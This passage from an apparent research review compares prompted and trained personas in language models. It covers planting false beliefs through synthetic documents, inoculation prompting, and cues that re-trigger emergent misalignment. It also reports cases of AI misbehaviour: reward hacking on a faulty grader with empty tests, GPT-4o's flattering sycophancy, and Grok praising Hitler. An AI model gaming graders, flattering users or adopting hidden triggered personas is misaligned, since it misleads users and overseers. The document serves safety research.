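The margin stayed positive for general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. It turned negative after a few exchanges for questions about the subject of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious sensations). When the dialogue was a debate between two AIs, the margin swung back and forth as the speaker changed. Lampinen and colleagues had also trained their probe on cases where the user asked for opposite answers, so these shifts are unlikely to be explained by the model simply following instructions. A science-fiction story presented as a story had a much weaker effect.

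These results make it hard to say that prompting in general leaves a model's representation of truth unchanged. The prompts that changed it may have done so because they state or act out the claims. Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for their false facts, and Lampinen and colleagues' dialogues had the assistant repeatedly assert its strange beliefs. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompt for Darwin mostly describes who he is, how he speaks and what he could not have known, and leaves the model to infer his errors. The studies also used different probes and models, so the content of the prompts is only one possible explanation. Testing a prompt that argues at length for the ether with Sturgeon and colleagues' statements and probes would help to show whether content explains the difference.

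### Training a model to believe its prompt

How deeply a model believes its prompt also depends on how it has learned to read prompts. An ordinary chat model often treats a false fact in the prompt as something it has been told, and writes that "the provided facts state" it. Sutradhar and Roger tried instead to train a single model to believe whatever fact its prompt contained.

Sutradhar and Roger generated over 10,000 false facts and several hundred synthetic documents for each. In every training example, the prompt contained one fact inside a special tag, and the model learned to predict a document that treated that fact as true. Ordinary SDF would store the fact in the weights. Here the fact is always in the prompt, so the useful thing to learn is to write as if anything inside the tag were true. They also added ordinary conversations, some with irrelevant facts in the tag, to keep the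 model from bringing up facts when they weren't relevant.

They tested the method, mainly on Qwen3-8B, with facts that had not appeared in training. An answer counted as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

| False facts used in training | Belief in new facts in the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.65 |
| 10,000 | 0.86 |

Learning not to name the prompt as the source explains only part of this rise. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the share of answers that relied on the new fact, whether or not they named the prompt, rose from 30% to 57%.

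Training closed much of the gap between prompting and SDF, but less of it when a user pushed back. On questions about indirect consequences, the trained model used most kinds of fact almost as often as a model with SDF on that one fact. It was weaker on facts about events after its original training data ended, which it tended to attribute to the prompt. It also abandoned a fact more often than the SDF model did when a user twice insisted that the fact was wrong.

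To test whether the model internally treated the facts as false, Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activations from the middle of the network into the words they make more likely. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared. These words appeared strongly in the original model when a false fact was in the tag, but in the trained model they appeared no more strongly than for true facts. The original model rarely wrote answers that accepted the false fact, so for this comparison it had to process answers written by the trained model. That could have made the words appear more strongly in the original model, but it wouldn't explain why they appeared so weakly in the trained one.

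In this experiment, the fact is in the prompt, where the developer can replace it at any time, but the model's habit of believing it comes from the weights. A prompted identity may be shallow in today's chatbots partly because their training teaches them to treat system prompts as instructions to follow, not as knowledge about the world.

It is unknown whether the method works for identities. Sutradhar and Roger do not claim that their model believes facts about its own situation, because they only measured its behaviour in those cases. In early tests of whether such facts could change how the model acted in misalignment scenarios, the tag had no clear advantage over an ordinary system prompt.

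### Directions and features that prompts and training share

Prompted and trained personas could differ in depth and still rely on the same parts of the network. The best-known evidence that they do is Chen and colleagues' finding that both can move a model along the same persona vectors, the directions that correspond to traits. To find the vector for "evil", researchers have the model write answers under prompts that call for evil and under prompts that call for its opposite, and keep only the answers that a judge model finds coherent and in character. The vector at a given layer is the difference between the two average activations:

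*v* = *h̄*_evil − *h̄*_harmless.

Adding the vector *v* to a model's activations makes it act more evil, and subtracting it makes the model act less evil. Researchers can also measure how far a prompt or a training run has moved the activations along *v*.

The directions exist long before assistant training begins. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3 7B, an open model. The first usable vectors appeared after 0.22% of pre-training. They had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, yet they could still steer the model after all three stages of post-training. Preference training reduced the evil and sycophantic traits most, apparently by weakening an existing direction. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that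 post-training selects among existing characters.

*The Assistant Axis* compares prompted roles with the default persona that post-training produces. Lu and colleagues had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and answer 240 questions under five system prompts per role. They then averaged the activations for each role. The axis is the average for the default assistant minus the average for all the roles. The default persona was at one end of the main dimension along which the roles differ, close to roles such as reviewer and consultant, and nearer the middle of the other dimensions. In Gemma 2 27B, the main dimensions were nearly identical before and after post-training.

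Researchers can therefore place a trained persona on the same map as prompted ones. But the trained persona here was the default assistant, which gets far more training than a sarcastic or Victorian persona usually would. The map also leaves out much of what the model computes, since it accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations in ordinary chats.

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, looked at individual features instead of broad directions. They used sparse autoencoders, which break each activation vector into a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features are tied to a recognisable subject or behaviour. They compared Gemma 3 4B as the default assistant, as one of four prompted personas (a janitor, a teacher, a factory robot and a dog called Poppy), and as the writer of a story about some other character.

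The prompted personas kept many of the assistant's features. A feature that makes the model comfort the user was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for all four personas. A feature for being Gemma, a language model made by Google, was active in 11% to 68% of samples, depending on the persona. Such features were almost always inactive in stories. The personas also activated other features, such as one for dogs and some linked to immersive storytelling. One of these was active in over 90% of samples for each persona but only 8% of samples for the assistant.

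In Danilov and colleagues' account, a model prompted to be Poppy the dog seems to keep the assistant's features and add a dog's. The comforting feature is a poor illustration of this, because the users in both the assistant and persona samples were expressing strong emotions, while the stories had no upset user to comfort. The Gemma feature is more convincing. The result fits the finding that prompted personas rarely defend their beliefs, but the study has no trained personas for comparison, so it can't show whether training suppresses the assistant's features or only adds to them, as a prompt does.

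*Personality Vector* (2025) made a direct comparison by giving Llama 3.1 8B a personality either by prompt or by fine-tuning. On a personality questionnaire, the activations of the two versions had a cosine similarity above 0.90 in every layer. This is weak evidence that the personalities match, because two versions of one model processing the same questions would have much in common whatever their personalities. Subtracting the original model's activations from both and comparing the remainders would be more informative.

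Even then, we shouldn't expect the prompted and trained versions to match perfectly, because trained versions don't match each other perfectly. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) extracted a direction for misalignment from Qwen2.5 models trained on different harmful data. Directions from training runs on insecure code with different random seeds had similarities of 0.75 to 0.84. The similarity between the directions for insecure code and bad medical advice was only 0.18 to 0.30. A prompted evil persona with a similarity of 0.3 to a trained one would therefore be at least as close to it as these two trained personas are to each other.

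## What happens when prompt and training are combined

A system prompt can conflict with the character a model has been trained to have. Zhao and colleagues tested a simple version of this conflict in the experiment described earlier, in which they trained Qwen3-4B to accept harmful requests. Their system prompts told the original and trained models either to refuse such requests or to accept everything, and to reply with a single word.

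| System prompt | Original model, requests accepted | Model trained to accept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
| Told to refuse harm | 0% | 26.2% |
| Told to accept everything | 76.1% | 100% |

Each opposing prompt reversed about three quarters of the answers. A few sentences of text were therefore enough to undo most of the effect of training that had reached 100%, but a direct order did not completely override the original model's training either. Zhao and colleagues take the answers that did not change as a sign that a default persona still influences the model whatever persona the prompt assigns. But simple addition reproduces all six rates to within one percentage point, if the log-odds of accepting are −8 in the original model and 8 in the trained one, the malicious prompt adds 9.2 and the safety prompt subtracts 9. One-word replies also can't show whether a model that accepts would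 go on to give useful help.

### How far a trained behaviour spreads

Developers often fine-tune a model with a system prompt in place, and the new behaviour may then appear only with that prompt or with every prompt. Zhao and colleagues propose a theory of which will happen, the persona hierarchy model, in which all of a model's personas draw on a shared default persona. On this theory, if the training prompt brings out a persona close to the default, training changes the shared part and the behaviour spreads to other prompts. If the prompt brings out a persona far from the default, training mostly changes that persona.

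Researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on four behaviours: mentioning goblins (a choice inspired by an incident at OpenAI), reasoning briefly, agreeing with a user's arithmetic, and reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. They trained each behaviour with 15 different system prompts, ranging from "You are a helpful assistant" to one that casts the model as the echo of an extinct society. They then tested each of the 120 resulting models with its training prompt and with the other prompts.

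Their measure of how closely a behaviour stays with its training prompt *s* is narrowness,

Δ(*s*) = *B*(*s*) − average of *B*(*s*′) over the other prompts *s*′,

where *B* is the rate of the behaviour. The average leaves out prompts that ask for the behaviour. For example, a Qwen model trained as a helpful assistant mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers with that prompt and 39.4% with others, so its narrowness was 16.6 points.

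Before any fine-tuning, Zhao and colleagues also measured how far each prompt shifted the model's activations from their default. They ran the model on 10,000 web texts with and without the prompt, averaged the last-token activations for each condition, and took one minus the cosine similarity of the two averages. Prompts with a greater distance tended to produce narrower behaviour after training. The correlation, averaged over the four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama, so distance accounts for roughly half of the variation in Qwen and a third in Llama. They treat distance only as a way to rank training prompts, because the relationship is stronger for some behaviours than for others.

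Using activation patching, Zhao and colleagues found that narrow behaviours depend more on the system prompt, and broad ones more on the marker that opens the assistant's reply. While a trained model processed a request, they replaced its activations at one layer, either at the system prompt or at the marker, with those of the original model. In the model trained to hack as a helpful assistant, patching the marker at one middle layer cut reward hacking from 72% to 46%. Almost any theory would predict this difference between narrow and broad behaviours, though, because a behaviour that appears with every prompt can't depend on the training prompt alone, and the marker is in every conversation.

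### Moving a prompt closer to the default

Two further experiments tested whether changing the distance changes the narrowness. In one, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to mention goblins, first with no system prompt and then with a persona prompt. On its own, the persona training raised goblin mentions to 63.8% with its own prompt and only 0.4% with others. When it followed the earlier training, it raised mentions with other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%, so its effect now spread beyond its own prompt. Training on goblins first also reduced the narrowness of later training in a different behaviour, sycophancy, from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

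In the other experiment, the researchers trained the model to answer ordinary web text the same way with a playful-mentor prompt as without it. This removed 94% of the prompt's distance from the default. Narrowness in later training fell from 18.5 to −0.1 points for reward hacking and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. The goblin result fits the theory poorly, because the behaviour still stayed mostly with its prompt after the distance had almost vanished. The other two results also have a more mundane explanation, which is that the model had learned to ignore the prompt and so could hardly tie a behaviour to it.

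The theory also suggests a way to stop a behaviour from spreading, which is to hold the default persona still during training. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty to the loss,

KL(*f*₀ ‖ *f*), with both models run without the training prompt,

where *f*₀ is the original model and *f* the one in training. With this penalty, the helpful-assistant model still mentioned goblins 61.0% of the time with its training prompt, but only 4.5% with others, down from 39.4%.

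They then used a version of the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any solution whose own test function ran without an error, so a model could earn full marks with an empty test.

| Training | Correct solutions, average over four prompts | Reward hacking, range over the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 44.0% | 42–55% |
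| With a standard penalty for any change | 40.3% | 0% |
| With the default-persona penalty | 44.2% | 0–0.2% |

Ordinary training produced a model that hacked 53.6% of the time even when the system prompt forbade it. The standard penalty prevented hacking as well as the new one did, but lost most of the gain in accuracy. That gain is only about four points on 150 problems, averaged over three runs, so the new penalty's advantage is less certain than the drop in hacking. The new penalty also removed hacking *with* the training prompt, where the theory would allow it to remain. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty kept the model from discovering the hack, so there was no hacking to confine. The result is useful to developers but provides little evidence about whether personas are separate inside the network.

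### Inoculation prompting

A prompt can also reduce how much a model learns an unwanted trait from its training data. The developer trains the model on examples that include an instruction to show the trait, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) described this method at about the same time, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

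Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on Spanish answers in capital letters. When every training example included the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English without the prompt, though often still in capitals. Similarly, training on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" taught the model to write insecure code but almost eliminated emergent misalignment.

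Their explanation is that the prompt makes the training answers more likely. Suppose a model would answer in Spanish 1% of the time without the prompt and 90% of the time with it. The loss on a Spanish answer, −log *p*, is 4.6 without the prompt and 0.1 with it. Training raises the model's score for that answer in proportion to 1 − *p*, which falls from 0.99 to 0.10, so training with the prompt changes the weights less.

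Context distillation leaves the prompt out of training, so the weights have to change to produce the behaviour without it. With inoculation, much of the behaviour can still depend on the prompt, because the prompt is present during training.

Some of the evidence supports this account. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each candidate prompt brought out the unwanted trait before training, and how well it then inoculated the model. The two measures correlated in four of five cases, at 0.57 to 0.90. In the fifth, no prompt made the model hack its tests before training, yet inoculation still reduced the hacking it later learned. This case fits the account less well, but it isn't decisive, because a prompt might raise the probability of hacking without raising it enough to show up in samples.

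An experiment by Tan and colleagues shows that a prompt's effect can depend on earlier training. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish when its system prompt was "You are Bob" and in capitals when it was "You are Alice". Then they trained it on Spanish answers in capitals, with one of these names in the prompt. "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, although the name had no link to Spanish before the first round of training. "You are Alice" worked much less well against capitals, for unknown reasons.

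Part of the effect may not depend on the prompt's meaning. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* repeated several of these experiments with irrelevant prompts, such as a fact about Venus or an introduction to a perfume designer. Some of these prompts also suppressed the trained traits, including the wanted ones, once the prompts were removed. The model had apparently learned to show the behaviour only alongside the text that had always accompanied it in training. Using thousands of rewordings of the inoculation prompt weakened this link, but in most cases the unwanted trait then returned along with the wanted one. The size of the effect varied a great deal, and in the Spanish experiment irrelevant prompts made the traits spread *more*. Each data point came from a single training run.

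### Traits that return with a cue

If a behaviour is still tied to the prompt used in training, restoring that prompt should bring it back. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) showed that much weaker cues can also bring the behaviour back, and that the problem isn't limited to inoculation.

Researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to standard questions. When one of those questions was changed so that the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. Training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless chat had a larger effect. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned without a system prompt. That rose to 25.0% with a system prompt asking for the answer as a Python string.

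Later training on good behaviour worked better. A model trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless examples gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt, though this was still about ten times its rate without the prompt.

Inoculation produced the strongest triggers. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on the facts about Hitler's life described earlier, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Each question about Hitler asked for a distinctive answer format, which normally becomes a trigger for the persona. Without inoculation, models that received this format gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time. Training with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" and then removing it brought that rate close to zero in most runs, but restoring the prompt raised it to nearly 100%. "When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back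 in some models, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which asks for the opposite. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the twentieth century, left far fewer triggers, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms (2026)* found a similar effect when the training prompts contained an invented word. Prompts that negated the instruction or replaced the word with an English synonym often still produced misaligned behaviour, though this varied widely between runs. In these cases the prompt acts more as a cue for what the model learned from the training data than as an instruction.

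The model's internal state predicts which prompts will have this effect better than the prompts' wording does. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) inoculated Qwen2.5 models against emergent misalignment and against writing in capitals, then tried many system prompts on them. The 7B models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no prompt and 48.1% of the time with the prompt used in training. For each prompt, they compared the model's activations just before its reply with its average activations on the training examples. The closer the match, the more of the trait returned, with rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.92. For similarity of wording, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.67 for misalignment and slightly negative for capitals. These results are only correlational, but they agree with Zhao and colleagues'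 finding that the state a prompt puts the model in helps to predict where a trained behaviour will appear.

How much misalignment returns when the inoculation prompt is restored depends partly on how the training data was made. Dubiński and colleagues used an inoculation prompt to have GPT-4.1 write deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions, then trained it on those answers with the same prompt. When they restored the prompt, 11.6% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts with a similar form or the opposite meaning no longer had any effect. In DeepSeek-V3.1, including the written reasoning in the training data cut the rate with the restored prompt from 6.3% to 3.1%. Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers and reasoning, so these results may help to explain why Anthropic, which has used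 inoculation in training Claude, reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

Another remedy, from *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), is to give the harmless training examples neutral, unrelated and negated prompts, so that the model learns which prompts should *not* bring out the trait. Inoculation may also do more than make a trait depend on a prompt. In *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present.

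### Nine combinations of character and prompt

The experiments described so far paired each trained behaviour with prompts that either opposed it or resembled its training data. *Side Effects of Character Training* tested full characters, in every combination of training and prompt. It took Qwen2.5 7B models that Maiya and colleagues had trained to be loving, sarcastic or misaligned, and gave each model each of the three characters' constitutions as a system prompt. Models in the test then judged one another's answers to moral dilemmas, and the study turned these judgements into a score for how well each combination fitted each constitution.

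The study divided the variation in scores between the trained character and the prompt. For each constitution it averaged the scores for each character and for each prompt, and added up the squared distances of these averages from the overall average. The share due to training is

100 × SS_train / (SS_train + SS_prompt).

| Quality scored | Share due to training | Share due to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
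| All three together | 78.5% | 21.5% |
| Misalignment | 42.6% | 57.4% |
| Sarcasm | 71.2% | 28.8% |
| Loving | 95.2% | 4.8% |

Training seems to dominate, but the formula leaves out the interaction between prompt and training, which a crossed experiment is best suited to measure. Suppose a prompt raises one character's score from 0 to 20 and lowers another's from 40 to 20. The average score is 20 with or without the prompt, so the formula would attribute 100% of the effect to training and none to the prompt, even though the prompt moved both scores by 20 points.

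The shares also depend on how strong the prompts and the training are. The loving constitution had little effect when given to the original model as a prompt, possibly because that model was already well behaved, so a small share for prompts is unsurprising. Each row refers to the quality being scored, not to the model trained to have it, so the figure of 57.4% doesn't by itself show that a prompt can easily remove the misaligned character. The individual scores do show that the loving prompt undid most of that character.

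The same study also tested prompting and training separately, which gives a more direct hint of a difference. The model trained to be sarcastic scored 140 points above the original for misalignment, more than the model trained to be misaligned (115). Prompting for sarcasm was highly effective but didn't have this side effect, and judges took the prompted sarcasm for an obvious performance. The study didn't match the two versions for how sarcastic they were, and the trained one had learned from another model's replies, so the result suggests a difference in kind but doesn't demonstrate one.

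### Choosing a character and changing one

The sum of log-odds that Berczi and colleagues proposed fits the conflict over harmful requests, but it is harder to reconcile with triggers. In the experiment with 90% insecure code, the coding prompt raised misaligned answers from under 0.4% to 25.0%, which multiplies the odds by more than 80. If the effects of prompts and training add, the same prompt must multiply the odds by as much in the original model. The original model gave no misaligned answers with the prompt, though its rate might be too low for an 80-fold increase to show. Still, it is hard to see why a request for a Python string would have such a large effect on that model. Measuring its token probabilities with and without the prompt could settle this.

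*Story Imprinting (2026)* trained Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 short stories about people. Half featured helpful characters who started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and half featured dismissive characters who talked about crows. In ordinary chats, the trained assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about 50% of the time and the dismissive characters' habit about 10%. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. In a related test, adding more of a character's features to the prompt (sarcasm, a closing sentence in French, answers in lists) mostly made that character's habit more frequent.

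The training had given the model both habits, and the prompt determined which one appeared. As a formula,

P(habit) = Σₖ P(character *k* | prompt) × P(habit | character *k*),

where the sum runs over the characters the model might play. Suppose the prompt raises the chance of the dismissive character from 10% to 90%, and training raises that character's chance of mentioning crows from nearly zero to 60%. Crows then appear in almost no answers with the prompt alone, in 6% with training alone, and in 54% with both. The prompt's effect on crows depends on what training has attached to the character, so no fixed amount for the prompt can describe it.

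At least two things about a persona can therefore vary, how likely the model is to adopt it and how the model behaves when it does. Training and prompting might each change both, so this doesn't show that they work through separate mechanisms. Training a model on facts about Hitler makes it more likely to adopt his persona, as a prompt does. Berczi and colleagues attached a persona to a cue without any training, by putting tagged facts in a prompt, much as inoculation attaches a persona to a system prompt.

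A fair test would put several hundred of the bee and crow stories in the prompt of a model that was not trained on them, and then make the model helpful or dismissive. If its habits change with the character, as they do after training, the interaction comes from how models represent characters, whether the stories are in the prompt or the training data. If the model responds to the stories but mentions bees and crows equally often whether it is helpful or dismissive, then training on the stories has an effect that a prompt of that length does not.

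## What deployed products show

Commercial chatbots sometimes change character by accident, and developers occasionally publish explanations in which they attribute the change to the prompt or the training. These accounts cover far more conversations than any experiment. They show how far a change spread, how long it lasted and how easily the developer reversed it. But they can't show that prompting and training have different kinds of effects, because no developer put the same content into both in matched amounts. Developers also choose what to disclose, and they have published few measurements.

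### Goblins outside the nerdy persona

In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was using the word "goblin" 175% more often than before and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to both a prompt and training. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which added a system prompt describing a playful, wise mentor. OpenAI trained its models to play this part with a reward that applied only when the prompt was present. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem.

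By GPT-5.4, responses under the Nerdy prompt made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's total but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The average response with the prompt therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as the average response without it. But when OpenAI tracked these mentions during training, they rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt as with it, so the habit was not confined to the prompt.

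If the effects of prompt and training add up in log-odds, as Berczi and colleagues proposed, rare mentions should grow by about the same proportion with any prompt. Odds and probabilities are almost the same for rare events, so training that adds 1.6 to the log-odds multiplies the rate by about five. For example, mentions might rise from 1% to 5% of answers with the Nerdy prompt, and from 0.01% to 0.05% without it. However, "nearly the same" is a loose description, and testing the formula would require the rates themselves.

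Zhao and colleagues would attribute the spread to a change in the default persona that all prompts share. OpenAI also describes a more ordinary cause, which is that answers the model wrote during reinforcement learning became examples for later supervised fine-tuning. The data for GPT-5.5 contained many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. If those examples came without the Nerdy prompt, the model learned the habit from them directly, and the habit didn't have to spread from one prompt to another.

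GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less often after OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality, but the trained habit remained. GPT-5.5 never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had begun training it before finding the cause of the habit. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction against goblins to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool. It also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back. The instruction therefore seems to suppress the habit without removing it from the weights, although OpenAI doesn't report how often goblins appear with and without the instruction.

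### A flattering update to GPT-4o

According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o changed the default persona of ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes this to the training. The update combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's standard tests and a small trial with users had both gone well, though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off.

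An OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, first blamed the system prompt for GPT-4o's sycophancy, but OpenAI later confirmed that the prompt wasn't the cause, according to Willison (2025) in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*. Willison published leaked text of the prompt from before and after the first fix. The old prompt told the model to "match the user's vibe", which seemed to explain the behaviour, and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Willison later added that the new prompt was only a temporary workaround until OpenAI could bring back the earlier model.

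OpenAI says it changed GPT-4o's prompt to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly", but it has published no measurement of how well the change worked on its own. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that system prompts are easy to modify but have a more limited effect than post-training. For GPT-5, OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 chat model. In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The new reward may explain only part of the improvement, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o in many other ways.

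In *FIGS* (2026), a system prompt that told eight newer models to prioritise accuracy made all of them less sycophantic, but it also made them worse at supporting users when support was the right response. The failure rate in 110 such cases rose from 0.9% to 25.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 5.5% to 41.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and about half of the new failures were severe. OpenAI's emergency prompt may have had a similar side effect. Training might too, since rewarding a model for being less sycophantic can also overcorrect, but *FIGS* tested only prompts.

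### Old instructions in Grok's prompt

In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that a software update had accidentally added outdated instructions. After running experiments to find the cause, xAI blamed three of them: that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". According to xAI, these lines made Grok put engaging replies ahead of its core values and repeat the hateful views of earlier posts in a thread. xAI said its other services were unaffected.

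Outside observers suspected a different line of the prompt. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) points to a public change made over the 4 July weekend, which told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. In both explanations, the prompt caused the posts, and xAI's is based on tests that outsiders could not run. None of the quoted lines mentions Hitler or Jews, so that content must have come from the weights, other users' posts, or both. A differently trained model given the same instructions might only have been rude.

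The New York Times came closer to an experiment by giving Grok several of xAI's past system prompts and asking it 41 political questions with each. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* reports that the changes up to 11 July moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. Answers about abortion and discrimination still leaned left. A version for businesses, which runs without these prompts, was much more neutral. The newspaper saw the answers on social issues as a sign that system prompts give Musk only limited control. Training may explain those answers, but prompts about distrusting the media and being politically incorrect may also have had little bearing on abortion.

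### How quickly developers reversed the changes

Grok's prompt had caused trouble twice before. In February 2025 it included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. A company engineer quoted by Fortune (2025) said xAI removed the instruction as soon as users pointed it out. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Gizmodo quotes xAI's statement that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that the company had already reversed the change.

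| Episode | Where the change was | What the developer did | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, May 2025 | Prompt | Reversed the edit | Less than two days |
| Grok, July 2025 | Prompt | Disabled Grok on X, then deleted the instructions | 16 hours until Grok was offline |
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Weights | Changed the system prompt, then restored the earlier model | About two days from full release to the new prompt; the restoration began the next day and took about 24 hours |
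| Goblins, 2025–26 | Weights, most visible with one prompt | Withdrew the prompt, removed the reward and filtered the training data | About four months from discovery to withdrawal of the prompt; the habit was still present in GPT-5.5 |

As expected, the prompt changes were the quickest to reverse, but the gap is smaller than it looks in the table. Much of the time went into noticing the problem and finding its cause, and people report praise for Hitler sooner than mentions of goblins, which OpenAI at first considered harmless.

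GPT-4o also shows that a developer can undo a trained change in about a day by going back to the previous weights, but this also undoes everything else in the update. Going back was a much less attractive fix for the goblins, which had appeared in several successive models. To remove one habit and keep the rest of the model, a developer has to train the model again. That training may be brief, as it was for the model that had learned to write insecure code.

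What a model writes under a prompt can affect later behaviour even after the prompt is deleted, through search results or through training. Later in July, users who asked the new Grok 4 for its surname sometimes got unwelcome results. The model had no surname, so it searched the web, where it could find the viral meme about "MechaHitler". xAI responded by instructing Grok to "represent the identity you already know" and not to trust outside sources about itself; Willison (2025), in *xAI*, quotes the instruction and the company's explanation. xAI was using a prompt to make the model rely on its training. At OpenAI, answers written with one prompt had become training data for the next model, so the prompt's effects persisted in the weights.

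### Recognising a model called Ava

A company can put its own name on another developer's model with one line in the system prompt. Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, found that such a model usually remains recognisable from its choice of words. Parikh asked 94 models to name a smell, a poet, a villain and so on in one word, and repeated each question eight times. The counts of each model's answers form its profile. To identify an unknown model, Parikh gives every candidate *m* the score

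Σ log [ (*n* + 0.1) / (*N* + 0.1*V*) ],

summed over the unknown model's answers. Here *n* is how often *m* gave the same answer to the same question, *N* is how many answers its profile holds for that question, and *V* is the number of different answers from all models, plus one. The candidate with the highest score wins. Suppose the unknown model answers "petrichor", the smell of rain on dry ground. If one candidate gave that answer six times out of eight and another never did, this single word makes the first candidate 6.1/0.1 = 61 times as likely, relative to the second. Forty answers identified the right model 92.5% of the time, against 1.1% by chance.

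Fourteen of the models then answered up to 31 questions under different system prompts. The table shows how often the method picked the right model from all 94.

| System prompt | 10 questions, twice each | 20 questions, twice each | 31 questions, twice each | 31 questions, four times each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 60% | 82% | 89% | 94% |
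| "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." | 56% | 74% | 86% | 91% |

The Ava prompt lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points. The prompt without a name lowered it by 6 to 9, so Ava accounts for only 3 to 8 points more. Trained habits of word choice persist under an assigned name, at least when the prompt contains so little detail. The name Ava is unlikely to change which smell a model names, whereas a detailed persona, such as a Victorian sailor, might change many answers. Parikh cites Chen and colleagues (2026), who found that one sentence about tone cut the score of another method for recognising copies of a model from 0.978 to 0.547.

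Some of these habits may not come from training. Parikh reached the models through a service called OpenRouter, which charged for 1,247 input tokens for a one-line question to Grok 4.7, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Most of those 1,247 tokens must be text that Parikh didn't write and couldn't read. Grok 4.7 was one of the fourteen models, so hidden text may have shaped its answers both with and without the Ava prompt. Settings also matter. With written reasoning turned off, Kimi K2.5 gave answers that the method attributed to its predecessor, Kimi K2.

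Parikh's formula identifies a model from its answers, so the result also doesn't show that the model itself knows which model it is or holds to its trained identity. In Lehr and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o favoured Gemini when a prompt told it that it was Gemini, but it may well have kept its usual taste in smells and poets. The fourteen models answered only questions such as "Name a bird" while they were called Ava, so it is unknown how many would have given their trained names if asked.
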